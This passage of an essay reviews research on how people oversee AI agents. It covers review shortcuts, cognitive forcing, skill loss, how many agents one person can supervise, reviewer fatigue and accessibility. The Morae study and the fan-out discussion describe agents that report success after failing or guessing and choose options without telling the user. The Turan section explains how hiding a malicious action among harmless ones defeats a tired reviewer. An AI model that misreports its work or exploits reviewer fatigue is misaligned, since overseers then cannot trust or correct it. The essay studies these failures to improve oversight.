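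Developers also skim. They glance at function names, read the agent's summary of its changes or ask it to draw a diagram. When the work is unfamiliar, they often just trust the agent. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gives the same request to two agents and feels safer if the answers agree. Agreement is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and users have little way of knowing whether they do.

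The developers had practical reasons for these habits. One compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Asking the agent to fix an error creates more work, because the agent may also change other parts of the code and the developer has to review everything again. An interface could reduce this work by showing what has changed since the last review and marking changes outside the requested fix.

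The researchers call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a throwaway prototype, and the developers said they relax their standards for prototypes. Trusting the agent because the work is unfamiliar is harder to defend. The Python results suggest that people with less knowledge miss more errors, so this shortcut removes scrutiny where the reviewer is already most likely to miss them.

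### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a suggestion. An interface might hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own judgement, or require the reviewer to answer a question before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

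*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early experiment on AI advice, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong suggestions, more than simple explanations did. People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, the benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for the motivation to do effortful thinking.

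Later results are mixed. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation, leaving them to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

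The experiment closest to reviewing an agent's work comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). The 214 participants received an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

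People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who considered a different step. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't show that asking about assumptions was better than asking nothing. In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions reportedly made people less accurate than the control group. That analysis also reverses the raw finding that faulty drafts were harder to judge, so there may be a mistake in how the researchers coded or described it. Participants thought considering a different step was more helpful, although the people who did so accepted faulty drafts most often.

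Designers therefore can't rely on users' preferences to identify which forcing design works, but they can't ignore those preferences either. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva warns that people typically abandon everyday products that demand mental effort, while professionals in fields such as medicine may be more willing to accept it. Forcing could also be unfair if it mainly helps people who already like to think hard, because it could then widen the gap between reviewers and do least for those who most need help.

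A modest use of the idea would be to ask reviewers to write down the result they expect before running a test. A reviewer who has typed "$0" for the refund example is more likely to notice when the program returns $40. This might have helped in the five cases where participants produced the revealing evidence but overlooked it, though none of these experiments tested the method. It would not help a reviewer who never thinks to test a refund.

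*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer who would have to redo a whole analysis to verify it is likely to accept it, whatever question appears in the interface.

### Review as a job

The people in these experiments reviewed AI output for a single session. Some workers must do this every week, and they can lose interest in the work as well as tire within a session.

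*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* treats this as a problem of job design. Four groups of three people, from psychology and computer science, had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers combined the groups' requests with an existing theory that good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

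Faas and colleagues used this framework in their three-month study of eight tutors. The tutors oversaw a learning assistant that 159 students used, with 2,493 interactions in total. Each week, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They had enough freedom and the workload was manageable, but the work was repetitive, and one tutor described it as "like a chore". They also felt cut off from the students, whom they considered the point of tutoring, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. Another complaint was that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

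The tutors particularly valued the conversation filter and the page for sharing cases, which were among the interface changes introduced in week nine. Some tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, so the new page met an existing need.

If people pick the conversations that interest them, they may miss errors in short, boring ones. Assigning each reviewer a few random conversations as well would reduce that risk. After the sharing page was added, all but one tutor rated the task as just as connected to other people as before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact made its absence elsewhere more noticeable. The tutors also used the new interface for only about three weeks.

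The new interface could not settle the tutors' doubts about their impact, because the course had made only one update based on their feedback, so there was little effect to show. The lecturer reasonably wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change an assistant that students were using.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. They noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback, such as criticising a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. A display can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody responsible for the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give. Until that is decided, nobody can count the errors the tutors catch. The study did not measure this, so it shows that an interface can make oversight more pleasant, but not that the tutors became better at it.

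### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond boredom and that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, a person needs knowledge of the subject, a critical attitude and a current picture of what the agent is doing. All three fade when people stop doing the work themselves, as with Bainbridge's plant operators, so overseers become worse at judging the agent while trusting it with more.

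Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, simple summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk that follows from how companies train these systems, and they don't show that it has happened.

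They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but expect a decline in the judgement people need to use explanations. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this and that current rules still require oversight.

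The argument depends on the empirical claims that people need skill in the underlying work to catch errors in it, and that overseeing AI reduces that skill. The results by Python level fit the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, partly because Mitchell and colleagues draw largely on studies of people who use AI to help with their own work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of agents did no worse at finding defects, though they might have if that experience had reduced their skills. That comparison is small and relies on self-reports, so it can't settle whether overseeing AI reduces skill.

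### What studies of skill loss have found

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely for other patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

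That would be a serious loss if AI caused it. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the clinics could also have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the finding as a "signal", its label for results that come from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

A newer Norwegian trial tested the question more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

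| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing access to it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they used it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase, and ordinary learning over the months of the trial could have hidden a decline in that group.

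Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally and concluded that the AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. The colonoscopy research as a whole doesn't support a general claim that using AI destroys skill.

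It may still underestimate the risk for people who oversee agents. A doctor with AI assistance continues to steer the camera and examine the bowel, but someone who hands a whole programming task to an agent may get no practice.

Experiments in which AI supplies answers come closer to that situation, and their results are less reassuring. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did reading comprehension problems, and about half of them had AI help at first. Everyone did the last three problems unaided. People who had used AI solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the others, and they also skipped more. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the AI probably caused the difference. But the test came immediately after the AI was removed, so it may have measured a reluctance to resume hard work more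 than a loss of ability.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants in this study chose whether to ask, so part of the gap may reflect who needed help in the first place. Those who used AI also did better with it than alone, so judging an overseer's competence by the work they produce with an agent may overestimate it.

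*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library, though how they used the AI seemed to matter. It concludes that such results do not establish lasting skill loss.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a narrower worry, that people may never acquire a skill if an agent does the work while they are learning. This worry applies directly to the developer who released a feature in Go. None of these studies spent months following people who oversee agents to measure whether their detection rate fell.

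Mitchell and colleagues propose several precautions that would make sense even if the decline turns out to be modest. Organisations could have overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still catching problems, and respond to missed ones with a break or retraining. The researchers acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might then concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

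Some of the proposals are impossible for a person working alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer not benefit from approving the agent's output, but someone who asks an agent for a household budget wants the budget. That person also has nobody to rotate with. They could still occasionally work out one month's figures by hand and compare them with the agent's, which would give them some practice and might turn up a missing refund.

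## Supervising many agents at once

A person can watch one agent closely, but with several running they have to keep choosing which one to watch. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish research institute RISE, reports that a colleague can have seven agents running in parallel, each in its own terminal (a text window for commands), and that this is no longer unusual. An experienced person may be able to start seven agents without being able to supervise them all. Roboticists have a formula for how many a person can supervise.

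### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again, including time to understand the problem and decide what to do.

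Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction, and needs the person only for the interaction. The number of robots a person can handle is therefore the number of interactions that fit into one cycle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that the person is dealing with while the others work.

Suppose an AI agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 4 minutes. One overseer can then supervise an estimated 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents. After helping one agent, the overseer spends 4 minutes on each of the other five, which takes 20 minutes, and returns to the first agent just as it needs help again.

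Suppose the interface doubles one overseer's interaction time to 8 minutes, perhaps because a screen reader reads aloud information that other people take in at a glance. The estimate falls to 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5, so this person can handle three agents with some time to spare, even though the agents are the same and the person may judge their work just as well. An employer who assigned everyone six agents would be giving this overseer 48 minutes of work in every 28-minute cycle.

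Only the ratio of the two times matters, so either halving the interaction time to 2 minutes or doubling the neglect time to 40 raises the estimate to 11. But the two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person ends up worse off. Similarly, a user might spend 12 minutes per interaction on a detailed brief so that an agent can work for 40 minutes. That user can handle 40 ÷ 12 + 1 = 4.3 agents, fewer than before, although the brief may be worth writing if it improves the work.

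### What the formula leaves out

The estimate of six agents assumes that the overseer is busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, the estimate falls to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 agents.

Averages also hide rare long interactions. Nine interactions of 2 minutes and one of 22 minutes average 4 minutes, so the formula still gives six agents. But while the overseer spends 22 minutes on the difficult case, the other five agents will all reach the end of their 20 minutes and need help.

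Cummings and Mitchell added such waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the overseer is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the agents in the example wait an average of 4 minutes, the estimate falls to 3.5, the same as when the interaction time doubled.

To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a mission against air defences. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds because they were queuing behind another aircraft for the operator's attention. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds. In the busier sessions, including these waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four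 displays the operator used.

The smallest reduction came with the most automated display, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another display highlighted busy periods in advance and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each display, so the comparison is weak, but designers of agent dashboards should probably worry that a panel of suggestions could also distract supervisors from the agents.

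The time it takes to switch between agents is harder to measure. An overseer who turns to a different agent has to recall its task and find out what it has done. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this time from the rest of the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich expect it to grow with the number of robots, and suspect that it is the main limit on how many robots one person can control, however capable the robots are.

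If so, the interaction time depends on the number of agents. Suppose it is 4 minutes with one agent and rises by half a minute for each agent added. With five agents it would be 6 minutes, and the formula would give a maximum of only 4.3 agents. With four it would be 5.5 minutes, and the maximum would be 4.6, so the overseer in the example could manage four agents instead of six.

Neglect time is uncertain too, because it depends partly on the person. *Fan-Out Revisited (2025)* distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long the person believes it can. As the gap widens, people fall further short of the number of robots they could handle. The study also found that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out. An overseer who checks an agent every 5 minutes when it could safely run for 20 has time for only 5 ÷ 4 + 1 = 2.25 agents. One who expects it to run for 40 minutes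 can start more agents, but each may spend half that time stuck or doing the wrong thing.

For AI agents, the formula's most serious omission is unnoticed errors. A simple robot that meets an obstacle stops, which ends its neglect time. An agent that guesses the price of an aquarium ticket carries on and reports success. Under the formula, that agent needed no attention. Fan-out therefore estimates how many agents a person can keep working, which may be much higher than the number whose errors the person would catch.

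### Who copes with several vehicles

Experiments with uncrewed vehicles show that people have less attention to spare as they supervise more of them. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021) asked 46 people to keep three, five or seven simulated aircraft from running out of fuel. Participants also had to press a pedal whenever a buzzer on their shoulder vibrated. The more aircraft they managed, the more slowly they responded to the buzzer and the more often they missed it. With practice, responses were about 4% to 5% faster on the second day.

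Average scores nevertheless rose with the number of aircraft, because each additional aircraft gave operators more chances to earn points. A manager who looked only at scores would have concluded that seven aircraft were better than three, without seeing how little attention the operators had left for anything unexpected.

Software that handles part of the work can free some of that attention. In a US Army study, *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles, two of them uncrewed, while watching camera views for armed people. A software assistant called RoboLeader did nothing, kept the vehicles the right distance apart, or both managed the distance and suggested routes.

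| Help from RoboLeader | Targets detected | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 69.1 |
| Spacing | 65.3% | 55.2 |
| Spacing and routes | 63.5% | 47.5 |

The route suggestions made the job feel easier but did not help people detect more targets. This is a reason not to rely on overseers' own sense of how well they are coping.

RoboLeader also narrowed the gap between people with low and high spatial ability, which Wright and colleagues tested by having participants imagine facing in different directions. Without RoboLeader, people with low scores answered 57% of questions about the current situation correctly, compared with 84% for people with high scores. With it, the low scorers nearly caught up. An employer who selected operators by their performance without RoboLeader would have turned away people who could do the job with it.

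Gaming experience predicted performance in several studies. People in the Army study who often played action games knew more about the current situation, and Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) found the same for frequent players in another multi-robot task. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) had 101 people supervise several simulated aircraft. People with more gaming expertise tended to perform better on a demanding surveillance task and feel less distress. Women did no worse than men once the researchers accounted for gaming experience, so researchers who ignore gaming experience could mistake a difference in practice for a difference between the sexes.

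None of this shows that gaming causes the advantage, since people who are good at tracking many things may enjoy games more. The gamers in Lin and colleagues' study also placed more trust in the automation when the work was demanding, which would be a weakness if the automation were wrong.

The evidence on attention control (the ability to concentrate on what matters and ignore the rest) is mixed, perhaps because researchers measure it differently. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) found that it affected how well people managed four ground robots along with other duties, especially secondary ones such as watching gauges. Wright and colleagues, who used a questionnaire, found no significant effect on reported workload. Mashburn et al. (2024) used short tests instead, and found that attention control predicted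 performance at simulated multitasking work better than tests of acquired knowledge did. The simulated work involved no vehicles, so the result is more relevant to an office than to an aircraft control station.

*Statistical Modelling Of Networked Human-Automation Performance Using Working Memory Capacity* analysed people supervising several aircraft and found that their working memory capacity changed how much a heavier load or poorer messages affected them. An interface can reduce the demand on working memory by displaying what an overseer would otherwise have to remember, such as what each agent is doing and what it last asked. Most people who supervise AI agents have never taken a selection test, so the display has to work for users with any working memory capacity.

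### Alarm floods and agents' notifications

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats a supervisor's attention as a scarce resource and mentions alarm management as one field that has studied how to allocate it. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have long struggled with alarms. When a pump fails, nearby pressure, flow and temperature readings may all leave their normal ranges within a minute, and each can set off its own alarms. In such an alarm flood, the operator cannot read the messages as fast as they arrive, and the one that identifies the pump may scroll out of sight.

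The best-known guidance on alarms is in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both reserve the word "alarm" for a signal that requires the operator to respond. A commonly cited benchmark is that one operator can handle an average of about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and that more than ten in ten minutes is a flood.

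In the fan-out example, six agents on a 24-minute cycle would need attention every 4 minutes on average, two and a half times as often as the plant benchmark. The comparison is rough, because plant operators have other duties and an agent's question may be easy to answer. It still suggests that six agents would leave a supervisor little time for anything else.

Agents can also cause floods of messages. If a company's login service fails, all six agents may stop within a minute, and each may send several messages about the step it could not complete. One notification that names the login service and lists the six affected tasks would be far more useful. A "task finished" message usually requires no immediate response, so under the plant rule it belongs in a list the overseer can read later.

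Better-timed messages could also help. Boehm and colleagues found that people's spare attention varied within seconds, depending on what had just happened in the task, and was partly predictable. An interface could hold a routine message until the overseer has finished answering another agent, but it should immediately show a warning that an agent is deleting files.

Reducing notifications helps only if the system still sends the ones that matter. Chen, Barnes and Kenny made RoboLeader's recommendations unreliable, so that it either raised false alarms or missed real problems. The type of error affected how well people detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Designers therefore need to know which kind of error a notification system tends to make, as well as how often it is right, because false alarms waste an overseer's attention and misses let the overseer believe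 that all is well.

### When more review makes a system less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) argues that sending every uncertain action to a person to avoid missing something can backfire. The argument is based on a computer model, not a study of people at work.

Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Simple rules and an AI model gave every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

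The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first but tires after a certain number of reviews, called the capacity:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

A reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action stays at 100% until the reviewer reaches capacity, then falls, but never below 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the chance is 100% up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

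While the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is falling, each extra review lowers it by two percentage points for every later dangerous action. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, a reviewer who is first asked to approve one harmless action will catch 0.2 fewer of them on average. Sending too few actions for review is also dangerous, because the software then lets harmful ones through, so the safest setting is somewhere in between.

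| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages missed are high because the software was poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones in this difficult set. Turan claims only the general pattern, which follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. A reviewer who caught a constant 30% of the dangerous actions they saw would always catch more by seeing more. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which supports the direction of the curve, but they started far below the perfect reviewer in the model. The 64% figure is not a suitable target for a real team.

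An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a reviewer capacity of 25 actions, Turan compared a policy that sent 88% of harmless actions for review with one that sent 26%. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under the first policy and never under the second. With about 250, both policies failed equally badly. A selective policy therefore increases the number of harmless actions an attacker needs but doesn't prevent the attack.

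Choosing which actions deserve review requires some agreement about what is risky. Turan had three labellers judge the same 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa was 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" labeller considered 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one considered 45 safe.

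However, the labellers were an AI model playing three roles, one of them a strict compliance officer. Turan gave the roles different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in, and the figure does not measure how often human reviewers would disagree. Human reviewers would plausibly disagree too, since installing a software package may be routine in one company and forbidden in another. If several people share a queue of requests, somebody has to decide which attitude to risk applies, or the outcome will depend on who opens the request.

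### Choosing which agent to look at

Separate terminals give an overseer a poor view of several agents. Adomaitis points out that the overseer can't easily see how far each agent has got, how their tasks relate, or how a decision in one terminal affects work in another. If one agent renames a database column while another writes code that uses the old name, both terminals may show steady progress despite the conflict.

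Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to direct a person's attention among robots, and each has an equivalent for AI agents. The interface can show every agent in turn, which takes no effort to use but gives urgent problems no priority. It can list all the agents with their status and let the overseer choose, which takes longer as the list grows. Or it can put the agent that seems to need the most help at the top of a queue.

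A priority queue saves the most effort when its ranking is good. Olsen and Goodrich warn that ranking robots by lack of progress will keep directing the operator to one with a broken wheel, even if the best decision is to abandon it. With AI agents, the same ranking would keep directing the supervisor to an agent stuck on a login page while another quickly emails the wrong clients. Ranking agents by their reported uncertainty can also fail, because an agent's reported uncertainty may be low even when it is guessing.

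It seems better to rank actions by what they could damage and whether anyone can undo them, using the log instead of the agent's own account where possible. The queue could also include a few agents chosen at random, so that the quiet ones get some scrutiny. Each entry should include the reason it was selected, since Olsen and Goodrich suspect that people take longer to understand a situation when they don't know why the system selected it. With a line such as "wants to email 40 clients; list changed since you last looked", the overseer would know the reason without searching the trace.

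Adomaitis suggests learning from real-time strategy games, in which a player directs many units by switching between an overview and close-up views. These games solve a similar problem, but they also reward fast reactions and good spatial ability. Given the results on gaming and spatial ability, a control room modelled on these games might suit people who already play them and make the work harder for people who don't. A plain list of the same information would give the second group an alternative.

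Designers can measure whether a view helps. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the person's results stop improving, or supplying more robots than anyone could use and counting how many are working acceptably at once. They caution that the task may set the limit, as when two targets need only two robots. Both methods would work for AI agents, except that an agent may look productive while it makes a mistake. A test would therefore also need known errors planted in the agents' work, to find out how many agents a person can supervise before the detection rate starts to fall.

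## Access for overseers with disabilities

A disabled overseer may not notice that an agent needs help if its alerts come only in a form they can't perceive. People who supervise several agents can have a similar problem noticing which one needs help. An overseer has to learn that the agent has acted or needs an answer, read what it did, reach the control and confirm that the control worked. A person who can't complete one of these steps will struggle to supervise the agent, even if they have good judgement.

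Suppose an AI agent needs approval to swap a refundable hotel room for a cheaper, nonrefundable one. The browser tab glows, a chime sounds, and a prompt shows the old booking in red and the new one in green above two small buttons. A blind person won't see the glow, a deaf person won't hear the chime, and a deafblind person will miss both and may need the message in braille. Someone with low vision who magnifies part of the screen may not see a prompt that opens elsewhere.

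A colour-blind person may then be unable to tell which booking is the old one. A person with dyslexia or a memory impairment may struggle to keep both sets of terms in mind while comparing them. Someone with a tremor may press the wrong button, and someone who controls the computer with a single switch may still be moving towards "Refuse" when the offer expires. If the prompt disappears once they answer, a blind person may have to search the page to learn whether the old booking still exists.

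Research covers these groups unevenly. Nearly all the direct evidence concerns blind and low-vision people, and much of it comes from programmers.

### Complaints about five coding tools

Haque (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, collected public bug reports and forum posts about GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenCode. A keyword search found 2,652 candidates from before mid-June 2026. Haque used three AI models to check whether each one described a visual accessibility problem, and kept the 600 that all three marked as relevant. In a manual check of 50 of these, 47 were relevant, two were uncertain and one was irrelevant.

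Software then grouped the 600 reports by topic. The largest group, with 262 reports, was about screen readers and other assistive technology. Another 215 were about contrast and colour, and 90 were about text size and control over the display. The remaining 33 did not fit any group.

Some of the reports describe oversight failing when users tried to operate the controls. In certain dialogs, the keyboard focus (the place on the screen where keystrokes take effect) moved away before people could reach the permission buttons. These users were allowed to decide and may have known what they wanted, but they couldn't enter their decision. Other buttons appeared only when a mouse pointer passed over them, which also blocked people who control the computer by voice, because they can't name a button they don't know is there.

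One visually impaired user of Codex had no way to tell when the agent had finished, so they periodically copied the terminal's text into another program and had it read aloud to check for differences. A colour-blind developer asked OpenCode for a different colour scheme because added and removed lines were hard to tell apart in a diff, which shows changes to a file. Some approval dialogs had so little contrast that people struggled to read the request they were supposed to judge.

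Enlarging the whole application to read the chat sometimes hid controls or cropped messages. One person who uses very large text found that a fixed header left little room to scroll through the conversation.

The number of complaints doesn't show how common a barrier is. The 122 Copilot reports came from only 57 people, and the five most active wrote 44.3% of them. Claude Code had the most reports, 263, but the keyword search also returned by far the most candidates for it, so it isn't necessarily the least accessible tool. A person who can't use a tool at all may abandon it without complaining, and the study excluded reports in languages other than English.

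An accessibility report can be closed without anyone fixing the problem. About 87% of the reports for both Copilot and Claude Code were closed. People closed most of the Copilot reports, while automated accounts closed 73.8% of all Claude Code reports. Maintainers had commented on 66.4% of the Copilot reports and 4.2% of the Claude Code reports. Remaining barriers can determine which tool a person uses. One blind programmer preferred Cursor's AI but felt forced to use Copilot because it worked better with a screen reader.

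### What programmers gained, and what they couldn't follow

*Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 of them blind and three with low vision. Each did a programming task with GitHub Copilot and used it in their own work for two weeks. All but one then returned for an interview.

Participants generally found that Copilot made them more efficient and made new technologies easier to learn. It also helped with work that had been difficult or impossible, such as designing a visual interface. One programmer turned users' comments into instructions for Copilot and sent it screenshots to inspect. This made the work much easier, but the programmer still relied on a sighted colleague for the final visual check.

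Participants, who used screen readers, spent an average of 11.7 of their 43.9 minutes of programming reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity. The study had no sighted comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of this time the screen reader added. Participants explained that review was hard because a diff mixes old, new and unchanged lines. A sighted programmer can compare these at a glance, but one participant said, "Since I can't scan visually, I have to remember what I just heard."

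When Copilot worked as an agent, its status messages confused participants. When it needed approval for a command, it announced "Action required: Run command in terminal", then returned to "Progress". Participants, one of whom told the interviewer "You are my accessibility feature", often had to ask what had happened and what to do next.

Another participant heard a message that the work had succeeded, but the terminal, in a separate part of the screen, showed an error. The participant learned of the failure only after the interviewer pointed it out. Both messages were available as text, but a person who hears one part of the screen at a time has no reason to check the terminal after hearing a report of success. An interface could avoid this by attaching the error to the success message.

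Many participants didn't know that Copilot had an undo button, which was attached to their own messages instead of to its replies. One participant asked Copilot in the chat to undo its changes, which seemed to work. But a typed request works only if the agent obeys it, as with Summer Yue's typed orders to OpenClaw, so it is a poor substitute for a button that people can find.

An inaccessible interface can also make an overseer look careless. One participant found it so awkward to review suggestions in the coding tool Cline that they often accepted them automatically and read the files afterwards. A company that looked only at approval rates might conclude that this person trusted the agent too much.

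Some overseers may even approve an AI's output by accident. Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers*, observed ten visually impaired programmers, all men, using Copilot. Many blind people move around a screen with the Tab key, which also accepts Copilot's suggestions, and one participant thought he had accepted a suggestion without meaning to. Another magnified part of the screen and sometimes missed suggestions that appeared elsewhere. Copilot also moved people to newly generated code, sometimes without announcing it, so they lost their place.

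Participants in this study nevertheless felt that Copilot gave them more control over their work, because they could delegate routine tasks and concentrate on larger decisions. One programmer, who reads braille, compared the role to a pilot watching a plane fly itself, and sometimes turned off speech to think without interruption. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues call such breaks "AI timeouts".

The two studies show conflicting needs that more announcements won't resolve. Some of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed wanted to hear more about what the agent was doing, while others complained that announcements of "Progress" interrupted the text they were trying to review. A sighted person can read while an icon spins, but speech has to deliver the status and the text one at a time. A reasonable compromise is to announce only what needs an answer and provide a keyboard shortcut that reads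 out the current status.

### When an agent chooses without asking

Even a fully readable account of an agent's work can leave out the choices it made. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem by giving four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week of everyday tasks. The agent was a version of TaxyAI, an open-source program that used GPT-4. Participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out.

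| What happened | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task correctly | 189 | 33% |
| It reported success but had clearly failed | 113 | 20% |
| It reported success although the request lacked necessary details | 107 | 19% |
| It reported success after choosing among several suitable options | 75 | 13% |
| It did not finish | 92 | 16% |

In one of the 75 cases where the agent chose, a participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning the others. Interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of the situations where the agent acted without clarifying what they wanted. The interviews covered six tasks per person, three of them ambiguous, so that percentage may come from only about a dozen cases.

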